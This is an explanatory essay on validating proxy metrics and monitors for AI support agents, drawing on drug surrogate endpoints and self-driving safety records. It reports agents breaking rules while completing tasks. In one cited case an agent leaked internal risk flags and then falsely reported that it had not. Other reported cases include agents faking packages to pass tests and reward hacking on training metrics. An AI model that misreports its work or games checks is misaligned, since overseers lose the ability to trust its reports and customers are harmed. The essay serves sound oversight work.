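Very low rates take a long time to establish. The shop would need 750,000 tickets without an alert to show, with the same detector, that fewer than one ticket in 100,000 leaks an address. At 10,000 tickets a week, that would take 75 weeks, and the agent would have to stay the same throughout.

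The formula also assumes that every task gave the agent a real opportunity to fail. If only 150 of the 3,000 tickets came from someone asking about another person's account, the upper bound for those requests is about 5 percent. The bound of 0.25 percent across all tickets holds only while such requests stay equally rare, and a group of fraudsters could make them more frequent in an afternoon. The bound also depends on how similar the tasks are. If the 3,000 tickets were 300 groups of ten near-copies that succeed or fail together, they would contain only as much information as 300 tickets, and the bound would be ten times higher.

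### How to estimate the share caught

The shop can plant harmless test cases. Staff create dummy customers and script 50 tickets in which someone changes a dummy's address without an identity check. They run these through the normal logs without telling the people on duty, then count how many get a response from a person. Counting responses instead of alerts also shows whether anyone is checking the alerts.

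If people respond to 20 of the 50, the estimated share caught is 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 28 to 54 percent. A cautious operator would assume 28 percent, which raises the upper bound on violations from 0.25 to about 0.36 percent.

Planted cases are only as realistic as their writers can make them, so staff should also read a random sample of real tickets that raised no alert. Suppose that in one week the shop confirms 12 violations from alerts, and staff read 500 of the other tickets and find one more. Scaled up to all the tickets without alerts, that is about 20 missed violations, so the detector caught 12 of about 32, or 38 percent. But finding one in 500 is consistent with anywhere from one missed violation to about 110, so the share caught could be anywhere from 10 to 92 percent. The shop can narrow the range by reading more of the riskier tickets, such as those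 involving account details, as long as staff choose randomly within each group and weight the results.

A detector's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the share of relevant cases it catches. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to read the crash descriptions that self-driving car companies file with the US government. The model was right 87 percent of the time about which vehicle struck the other, but it identified only seven of the 26 crashes where the contact location showed that the self-driving car was the striking vehicle. The companies write the descriptions, and Jang found that the model drifted towards their framing even when told to use only the contact points. In at least 46 percent of the crashes where another field on the form named a police agency, the description didn't mention police. A monitor that reads an agent's own summaries of its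 work is vulnerable to the same kinds of framing and omission.

An LLM judge's agreement with human reviewers can mislead for a similar reason. Baek and colleagues had people check a tenth of their judge's work, and the reviewers agreed with the judge on 99.3 percent of criteria in one set of tests and 95.6 percent in another. These rates are encouraging, but if only 2 percent of items are violations, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect reviewer 98 percent of the time.

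These estimates may not apply to a new kind of harm. Suppose the detector catches 80 percent of exposed accounts but none of the credits that customers talk the agent into issuing. If the two are equally common, it catches 40 percent of violations overall. If the shop then adds a tool for issuing credit and nearly all violations come to involve these credits, the share caught falls towards zero, and a quiet dashboard no longer gives a useful upper limit on the number of violations. The shop should estimate the share caught separately for each harm and repeat the test when the agent gets a new tool or model. Nobody can plant cases of a harm that nobody has thought of, and random reading is the only one of these methods that might find such harms.

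### Successful tasks that break the rules

Several benchmarks show that a good resolution rate is only weak evidence of safety, because agents can complete their tasks while breaking the rules. Advani points out that these runs are separate from false successes, since the tasks were completed. Many of them would pass a check of the payment ledger.

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as airline and retail agents on τ-bench and found violations in 27 to 78 percent of reported successes. They counted a success as free of violations only if the agent obeyed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every question. A shop that chose between Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-K2-Thinking by success rate on retail tasks would have picked Mistral-Large-3 (68 percent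 against 61), which broke more rules. Excluding successes with violations lowered Mistral-Large-3's success rate to 16 percent and Kimi-K2-Thinking's to 27 percent.

The gate treats an unanswered question the same as an unauthorized refund, so the range of 27 to 78 percent is not a rate of dangerous behavior. Cao and colleagues read all 131 of the airline successes that their judge, GPT-5, had flagged, and confirmed about 94 to 95 percent of the flags. The flags were therefore mostly right, but this check does not measure how many violations the judge missed.

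*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) turned 47 real cases of patient advocacy into simulations in which an agent deals with insurers, clinics and suppliers to get someone care. A program, rather than a judge, checks each action against fixed rules as the agent takes it. Across 14 models and 1,974 runs, agents achieved every required outcome 921 times, but they broke at least one rule in 254 of those runs (28 percent). In 164 of the 254, they lacked a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 achieved the outcomes in 81.6 percent of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66 percent, but each did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5 percent of its runs. The program leaves out 134 rules of conduct that require judgment, so the true share of successful runs that broke a rule may be higher than 28 percent.

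Counts like these depend heavily on which rules they include. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs (83 percent) by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model. One very common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which broke the protocol but may have harmed no one. An operator who sees a high violation rate should check which rules were broken.

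The violations that Baek and colleagues studied are closer to real harm. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea gave three unnamed large models 12 ordinary office and customer service tasks that involved sensitive data but no attacker. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every model ten times on every task. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, the agents did everything correctly and safely in 17 to 58 percent of runs in Singapore's environment and 15 to 35 percent in Korea's.

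In one task, a pushy customer whose laptop order is delayed asks for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. In Singapore's environment, two of the models handled the order correctly in all ten runs but broke a data rule every time. The third was safe in all ten runs and fully correct in eight. Measuring correctness alone could not have revealed the first two models' leaks.

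In one refund task, an agent found internal notes that marked the customer as a risk and reasoned that it must not share them. It then pasted them into its message to the customer, but reported that it had explained the need for a review "without revealing internal risk flags". A monitor that relied on that report would have raised no alert.

Baek and colleagues also recorded how often a safety check didn't apply because the agent never reached the risky step. For one model this happened in 19 percent of checks on one set of tasks, so its safety score of 80 percent covered only the remaining checks. This may help explain the contrast with the study by Cao and colleagues, in which all three models had perfect scores for protecting personal data. Those models may have been more careful, or they may have had few chances to leak anything in τ-bench. The leakage tasks deliberately expose the agent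 to secrets, so the shop can't use their failure rates to estimate how often its own agent leaks.

### Miles per disengagement

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of this problem. From 2014, California required companies testing them to report each time a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or a safety concern. Journalists and campaigners compared companies by the number of test miles per "disengagement". In 2019, Waymo drove 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise drove 12,221 (Claims Journal, 2020).

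By that measure the companies were nearly equal, but their later records differ greatly. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's permits after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again, while Waymo now does so in several cities. This doesn't prove that Cruise was less safe in 2019, since both companies changed their cars after that. But a count of takeovers by safety drivers was little help in predicting how a driverless car would behave after a collision.

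The figure also depended on the person in the driver's seat. Suppose two companies each test the same software for 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, and they take over 100 times. The other tells its drivers to wait longer, and they take over 10 times. The second company's figure is ten times better, even though its tests were riskier. Companies could also improve the figure by driving on easier roads. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called the figure "a messy statistic" because different teams reported different things.

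The reports covered only testing, so they left out cars that carried the public under a deployment permit. The DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but people compared them anyway. This year Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, criticized the delivery robot and robotaxi company Nuro because its figure had fallen from 2,044 miles to 646. The fall may have been due to worse software, harder streets or more careful drivers.

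In April 2026, California dropped the requirement. The state DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report system failures, stalled driverless cars, hard braking during tests, and miles driven.

### Crash rates and their limits

Crashes are much closer to the true endpoint, but a raw count rises with the amount of driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the monthly count of self-driving incidents rose slightly while the rate per mile fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the incidents came from several places while the miles came only from California. The shop should similarly divide its confirmed violations by the number of tickets that could have produced one.

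The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, made one of the most careful comparisons of self-driving cars and human drivers. Self-driving companies must report even trivial contact, while human drivers often report nothing, so IIHS researchers first estimated which of the self-driving crashes a human driver would probably have reported to the police. Only 22 percent of the 736 crashes qualified, according to Carrier Management (2026). The researchers could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available.

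Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the rate was 76 percent lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

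Waymo publishes its own, more recent comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure means about three such crashes where the human rate would have produced 58. In three areas there were none, and the formula for zero events shows how much each of those clean records is worth:

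| Area | Driverless miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate of serious crashes, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Los Angeles has a convincing record. Atlanta's record doesn't rule out a higher rate than human drivers have, though the results elsewhere make this unlikely. The zeros could also change, because Waymo lists a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

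These comparisons have other limits. Human drivers fail to report many crashes, and Waymo adjusts for this only in its figure for all injuries, so the gap in serious crashes may be understated. On the other hand, driverless cars often travel with no passengers to hurt. Jang found an injury in 28 percent of driverless crashes that met a common standard of severity, against 66 percent of human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. Jang found a similar problem with treating a tow as a sign of severity, since companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself even if it has little damage.

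The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is still strong, because an outside group and the company's own data agree on the direction. But it doesn't apply to other companies' cars. Similarly, an operator of an AI agent can't rely on another firm's safety record, even if both use the same model, because their tools and customers differ.

### Near misses

Serious accidents are so rare that safety researchers often count near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. California's new rule on hard braking is similar to this. Companies must report when a test car on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour brakes harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour).

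Hard braking is ambiguous, though, because a car may be right to brake for a child but may get hit from behind if it brakes for a shadow. After several rear-end collisions, federal investigators looked into whether Cruise's cars were braking unnecessarily. The new reports must therefore state what kind of object triggered the braking. A company could also reduce its count by making its cars slower to brake, which would be dangerous.

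To validate near misses as a surrogate, researchers would need to apply the trial-level test to software changes and see whether those that reduce near misses also reduce crashes. They would need a consistent definition of a near miss, a count per mile and enough crashes to measure. Deaths are too rare for this, but Waymo has had roughly 180 crashes with an injury, so a company of its size could start with those. It would still have to check whether the causes of minor injuries also cause deaths. In CAST, the drugs more than doubled deaths even though nonfatal heart trouble was about equally common in both groups.

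The ratio of near misses to accidents among human drivers won't necessarily apply to machines, because their crashes differ. Jang found that in serious rear-end crashes involving a self-driving car, the self-driving car was struck about eight times as often as it struck another vehicle. Human drivers struck and were struck equally often.

For the shop, a near miss might be the agent trying to change an address before checking the customer's identity and being blocked by the account system. Suppose version A makes 40 such attempts per 10,000 tickets and version B makes 10. Version B may be more careful, or it may be emailing changes directly to the warehouse, where nothing blocks them. Staff can compare the blocked attempts with the addresses on the warehouse's labels and run both versions on dummy accounts with the block removed. If the version with fewer attempts also causes fewer wrongful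 changes in these checks, and the same holds for later versions, the count is becoming a useful early warning. Until then, the shop should investigate any rise in blocked attempts, but it shouldn't reduce its transcript reviews because the count has fallen.

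## Keep the metric valid after launch

Suppose the invented shop has tested its metric and trusts it for prompt edits. The evidence comes from the customers, agent and incentives at the time the shop collected the data, and all of these can change after launch while the dashboard still looks healthy. Customers may send different requests, the shop may replace the agent's model or tools, and people or agents may begin to benefit when the metric rises.

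### When the tickets change

Under version A, 88 percent of tickets are marked resolved, and 75 percent of the marked tickets are truly resolved. Call that second figure the truth rate. Suppose half of the marked tickets concern refunds, with a truth rate of 65 percent, and half concern address changes, with a truth rate of 85 percent. In January customers return their presents, and refunds rise to 80 percent of marked tickets. Even if the agent handles each type exactly as well as before, the overall truth rate falls to:

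0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 85 = 69 percent

The operator would see more refund tickets and perhaps the same 88 percent marked resolved. The fall in the truth rate would stay hidden.

The shop can predict this fall by reweighting old data, as above, but only under two conditions, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state for medical trials in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*. First, only the mix of patients may change, so patients with the same recorded characteristics must respond the same way in both populations. Second, the old data must include patients like the new ones. Suppose a tenth of January's marked tickets concern gift cards, which the shop has never sold before. If the other tickets have a truth rate of 69 percent, the overall rate could be anywhere from 62 to 72 percent, and reweighting the old data cannot narrow that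 range.

Liu and colleagues estimate how much of the variation in a treatment's effect on individual patients a surrogate explains. Nobody can observe these individual effects directly, because each patient receives only one treatment, so they consider a range of possible relationships between a patient's results under the two treatments and report the score for the worst case. If the conditions hold, a score above zero guarantees that larger effects on the surrogate, suitably rescaled, tend to go with larger effects on the outcome. A score of zero means the data can't support the surrogate, though it may still be a good one. A positive score alone doesn't rule out the surrogate paradox.

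They applied the method to kidney disease, asking whether the change in kidney function after 18 months could stand in for the change after two years. The target was a trial of low-protein diets in 255 patients with advanced disease. The score was 0.60 when they learned from a trial of the drug dapagliflozin, 0.28 from a diet trial in patients with milder disease, and 0.00 from a trial of the drug aliskiren in people with diabetes. These scores are so uncertain that even the gap between 0.60 and zero could be due to chance. The treatments also differed between trials, which casts doubt on the assumption that only the patients changed. But an operator who relies on a vendor's validation from another company faces the same problem, because the answer may depend heavily on which company supplied the data.

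*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) points out that most methods for judging a new treatment by its surrogate alone assume that the old relationship between surrogate and outcome still holds. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, relax that assumption. They fit separate curves linking the surrogate to the outcome for treated and untreated patients, and estimate how much the curves vary between past studies. They then draw several hundred random curves with that much variation, apply them to the surrogate values in the new study, and count how often the treatment appears harmful. The shop could do the same with its past experiments to estimate the probability that a change does harm despite raising the metric. That estimate is reliable only if the new relationship varies in the same way as the old ones,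 which may not be true for a shop that opens in a new country.

Passing a new test on current tickets doesn't show that an old threshold is still valid either. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) includes a simulated case in which the treatment still affects the outcome only through the metric, but the same gain in the metric now changes the outcome by a different amount. The metric would pass Prentice's capture criterion in the current experiment, but predictions based on the historical data would be wrong.

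### When the agent changes

After a version change, the operator immediately sees the new share of marked tickets but not the new truth rate. Version B raised the share from 88 to 92 percent, while the truth rate fell from 75 to 70 percent. The same can happen if the company that supplies the model updates it, even when the shop releases nothing.

A change to an LLM judge causes a similar problem, because scores can move while the agent stays the same. Schultzberg gives a formula for a judge whose sensitivity to real differences varies between experiments for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. In his support-agent example, variation of 20 percent around the average would lower the trial-level R² only from 0.60 to 0.58. Variation that depends on the kind of change is more dangerous, because it can distort the relationship in either direction. The shop can detect a changed judge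 by rescoring the same few hundred old replies every month, since any shift in their scores must come from the judge.

### Approving changes on the metric stops the outcome data

Schultzberg points out that his approval rule removes much of the outcome evidence that could reveal a decline in the metric's validity. Under the rule, a team runs experiments only on changes with middling eval results. In his example, outcome data therefore come only from changes that move the eval by between −3.0 and +2.9 points. He proves that these data are compatible with any failure rate from 0 to 100 percent among the changes released without an experiment.

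The shop's program would still report the overall seven-day resolution rate. But if every ticket goes to the new version, the shop can't tell whether a 3-point fall came from the release or from January's refunds.

Random audits restore the missing comparison. The team runs a real experiment on a random share of the changes it would have released anyway. If staff chose the changes, they would tend to pick the ones they already doubted, and the results wouldn't describe the others. An audit doesn't have to delay a release, because the shop could launch the new version for 90 percent of tickets and keep the old one for the rest. With that split, the audit would need about 21,000 tickets, or a little over two weeks, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point fall in true resolution. An even split would need fewer than 8,000 tickets but would keep half the customers on the old version.

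Schultzberg simulated a team that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, pushing the eval gain beyond 2 points made the expected outcome worse. Without audits, the team kept releasing about 19 changes per period, and 31 percent of them failed to help, although the rule was supposed to limit failures to 10 percent. Monitoring the remaining experiments detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of runs. When the team audited 40 percent of its releases, it detected the problem in 96 percent of runs, typically three or four periods after the problem began, and went back to testing every change.

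That response worked better than updating the formula. Unhelpful releases during the bad periods fell from 59 per run to 23 when the team stopped using the rule, and to 31 when it used the audit results to update the estimate and carried on. After the break, no rule based on the eval alone could have kept the failure rate below 21 percent. These results come from one simulated kind of decay, and Schultzberg leaves the best audit rate open. A team that releases few changes would need to audit most of them to learn anything, so the shop, with only a handful a year, might as well audit them all.

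### How many tickets to check

Between releases, the shop can audit tickets instead of changes. Suppose staff draw 400 marked tickets at random and check the verified state of each. If the truth rate is 75 percent, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.042, or about 4 points either way

That is precise enough for a regular report, but not for deciding whether version B is worse than version A. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 75 to 70 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the shop needs:

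7.85 × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250 tickets per version

With 400 checks per version, the shop would detect that fall only about 35 percent of the time, but it would detect a fall to 65 percent about 87 percent of the time. At five minutes a ticket, 400 checks take 33 hours and 2,500 take 208. The shop should therefore decide how small a decline it needs to catch before it sets the size of the audit. It should also check some unmarked tickets, because service can get worse for those customers while the truth rate holds steady.

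Checking 100 tickets a week spreads out the work and gives a new sample of 400 every four weeks. But if staff run a significance test every week at the 5 percent level, they can expect two or three false alarms a year when nothing has changed. Schultzberg uses a sequential test, which is designed for repeated testing and limits the chance of any false alarm across all the tests. A team that wants a simpler method could test once a quarter.

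### When people are rewarded for the metric

*‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) uses the usual wording of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The rankings of employees by AI token use in 2026 are a good example.

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which ranked the 250 heaviest token users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that some employees ran agents for hours to raise their counts. The top user used 281 billion tokens, roughly 400 times the average per employee. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $1.4 million, but the token count doesn't show what Meta got for the money.

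A metric can evidently become a target without a formal reward. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes how Amazon employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial ranking called KiroRank. Amazon had told staff that token counts wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several told the *Financial Times* that they thought managers were watching anyway.

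Both rankings are gone. Amazon shut KiroRank down on May 29, according to the Miami Herald. Accounts differ on why Meta's ranking came down. Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*, cites a report that both companies dropped their tracking after employees gave bots useless tasks. But according to the notice on Meta's dashboard, the reason was that its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta said the employee had taken it down without being asked.

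A manager watching either ranking would have seen AI use rise but couldn't have told what share of it did any good. The reports don't estimate that share.

Counting tokens can be reasonable when the goal is simply to get people to try AI, because token use is then close to the true endpoint. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for the software research group DORA, Conaway (2026) accepts that a leaderboard can get reluctant developers to try new tools and can help a company find skilled users. Conaway still thinks the drawbacks outweigh these benefits, and recommends measuring what teams deliver. Conaway also gives Shopify as an example of a milder approach, in which the company replaced its leaderboard with a usage dashboard and added automatic limits to catch runaway agents.

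In a memo to Amazon's engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls token use and similar metrics "deeply flawed" and warns against making them targets. He also writes that they correlate well with the outputs that matter, and expects this to continue for some time. Both claims can be true. Productive teams may use more tokens because they have found good uses for AI, but we can't infer from that correlation what happens when someone uses more tokens to move up a ranking. More usefully, he advises managers to check whether the heaviest users' output has risen too, which amounts to an audit of a non-random sample.

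This case concerns staff incentives. The agents carried out tasks that people gave them, and none of these reports involves an agent trained to use more tokens. The shop would face the same problem if it paid its support managers a bonus for marked tickets, because a manager could edit the prompt to make the agent close tickets sooner.

### When the agent is trained on the metric

In reinforcement learning, developers let an agent attempt many tasks, score each attempt, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. If the shop uses the "resolved" mark as the score, closing a ticket without solving the problem gets the same score as solving it and is much easier.

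An employee has to think of a trick and may worry about getting caught. Training can produce such a trick without a plan or any intention to cheat, because it strengthens whatever scored well over thousands of attempts. The resulting habit can then affect every ticket the agent handles, not just those of a few competitive employees. In the extreme case, the agent marks all 10,000 tickets resolved, so the mark no longer helps distinguish resolved tickets from unresolved ones. The dashboard shows 100 percent, but if the work is no better than before, only 69 percent are truly resolved.

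The evidence from 2026 is indirect. Agents in Matter's study faked software packages to pass tests. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards complete-looking reports, but this is still untested. Schultzberg describes the break in his simulation as reward hacking, meaning that changes raise the score without helping users, but he programmed the break himself and trained no agent. Together these studies make the mechanism plausible, but the shop can't use them to estimate how quickly its metric would decay under training.

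Choosing among versions is a weaker form of the same pressure. Suppose the shop tests 20 equally good prompts on 500 tickets each and keeps the one with the most marks. Luck alone would make the winner look about 2.7 points better than average. Retesting it on new tickets removes the effect of luck, but a prompt that won by closing tickets early will score well again. Schultzberg adds that a team may keep editing a change until its eval score just clears the release threshold. Its releases then cluster where the risk of failure is close to the full 10 percent, rather than the average of about 5 percent.

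If the shop trained on the payment ledger instead of the mark, the agent might learn to refund people who aren't owed anything. Whichever score it trains on, the shop should keep one random audit sample that it never uses for training or for choosing versions. If the training score rises but the audited results don't improve, the agent has probably learned to raise the score without doing the job better.

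### What should trigger revalidation

The shop should write down its triggers before launch, because a team that likes a new version will find reasons to keep trusting the metric. The limits below are invented examples.

| Trigger | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| A new model or tool, or any kind of change missing from the log | Runs an experiment that measures true resolution |
| A new judge model or judge prompt | Rescores old replies and has staff label a sample of new ones |
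| A new ticket type passes 5 percent of tickets, or an old type's share moves by 10 points | Audits that type separately and recalculates the overall truth rate |
| The audited truth rate falls significantly below 75 percent | Stops approving changes on the metric alone |
| The share of marked tickets moves by 3 points, up or down, for no known reason | Reads a random sample of the affected tickets |
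| The metric starts to affect pay, rankings or training | Redraws the path diagram and gives the audit to people with nothing to gain |
| Six months pass without any other trigger | Repeats the comparison of marks and outcomes |

The last row covers slow changes that never cross a limit. While the shop revalidates the metric, it goes back to measuring outcomes for every change of the affected kind. It can keep the metric on the dashboard as an alarm, since a sudden drop in marked tickets is still a sign that something has broken.

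## Write the requirements for each metric

The invented shop's knowledge about its metrics is scattered across experiment logs, audit reports and a few people's memories, so a manager who opens the dashboard on release night sees only the numbers. The shop needs a short sheet for each metric that records which outcome it stands for, where the evidence applies, which decisions it can support and when it expires. Drug regulation shows what can happen without such a record. The FDA's public table of surrogates leaves out the strength of the evidence, and according to the Federation of American Scientists, drug companies still treat the listed surrogates as accepted when they design trials.

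### Three completed sheets

The table fills in the sheet for three of the shop's metrics. All the entries are invented.

| | Heartbeat | Tickets marked resolved | Alert for account changes before an identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome it stands for | The agent can work on tickets | No hand-off, and the customer doesn't return within seven days | The agent changed no account before checking identity |
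| Why not measure the outcome? | It takes a week, and a crash leaves 60 customers an hour waiting | No good reason if the decision can wait | Reading all 10,000 tickets would take about 830 hours a week |
| Context of use | Current hosting and work loop | Prompt edits, usual mix of tickets | Current model and tools |
| Evidence for | Stops when the process crashes or the work loop freezes | Tracked true resolution closely across five prompt edits | People responded to 20 of 50 planted cases |
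| Evidence against | Continues while the agent does the wrong thing | Version B raised marks and lowered true resolution | 30 planted cases got no response |
| Grade | Validated, for crashes only | Candidate | Candidate |
| Can support | Restarting the agent, withdrawing a release | Choosing ideas to test and tickets to read | Investigating, withdrawing a release |
| Can't support | Keeping a release | Keeping a release, paying bonuses, training the agent | Calling a version safe |
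| Audit | Staff freeze a test copy each month and time the response | 100 random marked tickets a week, plus some unmarked ones | 50 new planted cases a quarter, plus random tickets without alerts |
| Expires | After a year, or when hosting or the work loop changes | After six months, or with a new model or tool | After three months, or with a new model or tool |

Each sheet also needs the name of the person who has to act when an audit fails.

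The evidence against a metric gets its own row because it is easily lost in a summary. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, recommends the same for decisions about a whole agent. Its decision record lists failed tests, unresolved disagreements among experts, and the changes or failures that would reopen the decision.

For the alert, the sheet should include how high the violation rate could still be after a month without one. The shop's cautious estimate is that people respond to 28 percent of violations. Four weeks without an alert, or 40,000 tickets, would then be compatible with a violation rate as high as 3 ÷ (0.28 × 40,000), which is about 2.7 per 10,000 tickets, or 2.7 a week. The dashboard would be more useful if it showed "probably fewer than three exposed accounts a week" instead of "no alerts".

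The context of use is the hardest entry to write. If the shop wrote "all changes to the agent", it would rely on evidence from prompt edits when it switched models. If it wrote "edits to the greeting in refund emails", it would never collect enough evidence to fill in the rest of the sheet. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review*, a preliminary list of proposals from July 2026, describes the same problem in medicine and calls for FDA guidance on how specific to be. "Prompt edits" seems a sensible level for the shop because it makes many of them and they work in similar ways.

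Once a sheet expires, nobody should cite the metric in a release decision until someone has repeated the checks. The Federation of American Scientists similarly wants the FDA to re-examine its listed surrogates for drugs every year and drop any without a demonstrated link to outcomes that matter to patients.

### Which decisions each grade could support

The grades in the sheet come from the FDA and NIH. According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), a validated surrogate can support a drug's approval in a defined context without further studies to show the benefit directly. Validation usually requires a clear mechanism and several randomized trials in which the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the outcome. Observational studies can add support but generally can't validate a surrogate on their own.

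Surrogates that measure the disease itself or lie directly on its path are an exception. In hepatitis C, doctors consider patients cured if the virus is still undetectable 12 weeks after treatment. The FDA accepts this as a validated surrogate based on observational studies that linked it to later outcomes. The payment ledger is a similar case, because the shop doesn't need fifty experiments to establish that a customer whose refund appears there has been paid.

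Each grade applies to a metric for a specific outcome. A fall in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, is validated for the damage diabetes does to small blood vessels, but that doesn't validate it for the disease's other effects. Similarly, the shop's heartbeat is validated for crashes but has no grade for refunds.

The last two columns of the table below are a proposal. No regulator has adopted them, and nobody has tested whether operators who follow them release fewer bad versions.

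| Grade | Evidence in medicine | Proposed evidence for an agent metric | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Still under evaluation | Accurate readings and a plausible link to the outcome | Debugging |
| Reasonably likely to predict benefit | Strong rationale, too little clinical data | No known serious bypass, and agreement with outcomes in a few comparisons | Limited rollout with outcomes still measured |
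| Validated | Clear mechanism and strong clinical data | Correct predictions across many changes of one kind, or a direct record of the outcome | Full release, with random audits |

The grades apply to decisions to go ahead. Stopping needs less evidence, so a candidate metric can be enough to pause a release. A good grade for resolution is never a reason to accept a breach of a safety limit.

In a limited rollout, the shop might give the new version a random 20 percent of tickets. It would need about 12,000 tickets in total for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point fall in true resolution. Collecting them would take a little over a week, plus seven days to see whether customers return.

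### How accelerated approval has worked

Since 1992, the FDA has approved some drugs based on surrogates in the middle grade, through a program called accelerated approval. *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), an FDA draft guidance document, explains the process. For a serious disease that lacks good treatments, a company first shows that its drug improves a surrogate reasonably likely to predict benefit. Doctors can then prescribe the drug while the company runs a confirmatory trial, and the label must describe the uncertainty about the drug's benefit. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial verifies the benefit, and can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently.

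The agency admits that patients may take a drug that turns out not to help them, and that smaller, shorter trials reveal less about rare or delayed harms. It advises against accelerated approval when a confirmatory trial would be infeasible. The shop should likewise refuse a provisional release if it cannot measure the outcome afterwards.

Most of the evidence on the program concerns cancer. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) followed 166 approvals granted from 1992 to 2022, each for a drug to treat a particular cancer. By August 2024, 61 percent had become regular approvals, 18 percent had been withdrawn and 20 percent had reached neither outcome. The median time was 3.1 years to regular approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

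The share of drugs found to be beneficial depends on how benefit is defined. Of the 102 converted approvals, 34, or about a fifth of the original 166, had confirmatory trials showing that patients lived longer. The American Association for Cancer Research reported on a study of 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 43 percent had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, but the FDA had converted 63 percent. According to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*, FDA staff reviewed the program's first 25 years and concluded that more than half of the cancer approvals had a confirmed benefit.

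The gap exists partly because companies often use one surrogate to confirm another. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that this happened in more than half of accelerated approvals. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate Endpoints in FDA Accelerated Approvals* describes the same practice outside cancer. Conversion rates therefore overstate how often patients benefited. Counting only the drugs that extended survival probably understates it, since a drug can also help by easing symptoms. Only 35 of the confirmatory trials that Tibau and colleagues examined had reported on quality of life, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

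Defenders and critics of early access can both cite Naci and colleagues, who estimate that it gave patients on Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, about 76,000 additional years of life between 2012 and 2022. But only 45 percent of the roughly 179,000 patients received a drug for a use in which it extended survival, and 17 percent received one for a use that was later withdrawn. Medicare paid about $263,000 for each year of life gained, and three approvals produced 68 percent of the gain.

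Both readings seem right to me, or rather

 the two sides are counting different things: the typical approval did little for survival, and a few did so much that the total is large. The program's weakest part was confirmation, which took years and often stopped short of the outcome patients cared about. An agent's operator can usually do much better on both counts. The shop's limited rollout gets its answer in a little over two weeks, and it measures true resolution.

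The shop still has to arrange this before the rollout begins. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before approval. When a trial was already running at the time of approval, conversion took a median of 2.8 years, against 5.6 when it wasn't. Companies may have started earlier on their most promising drugs, so the head start may not explain the whole difference. But the shop has another reason to start early, because once every ticket goes to the new version, there is no comparison group left.

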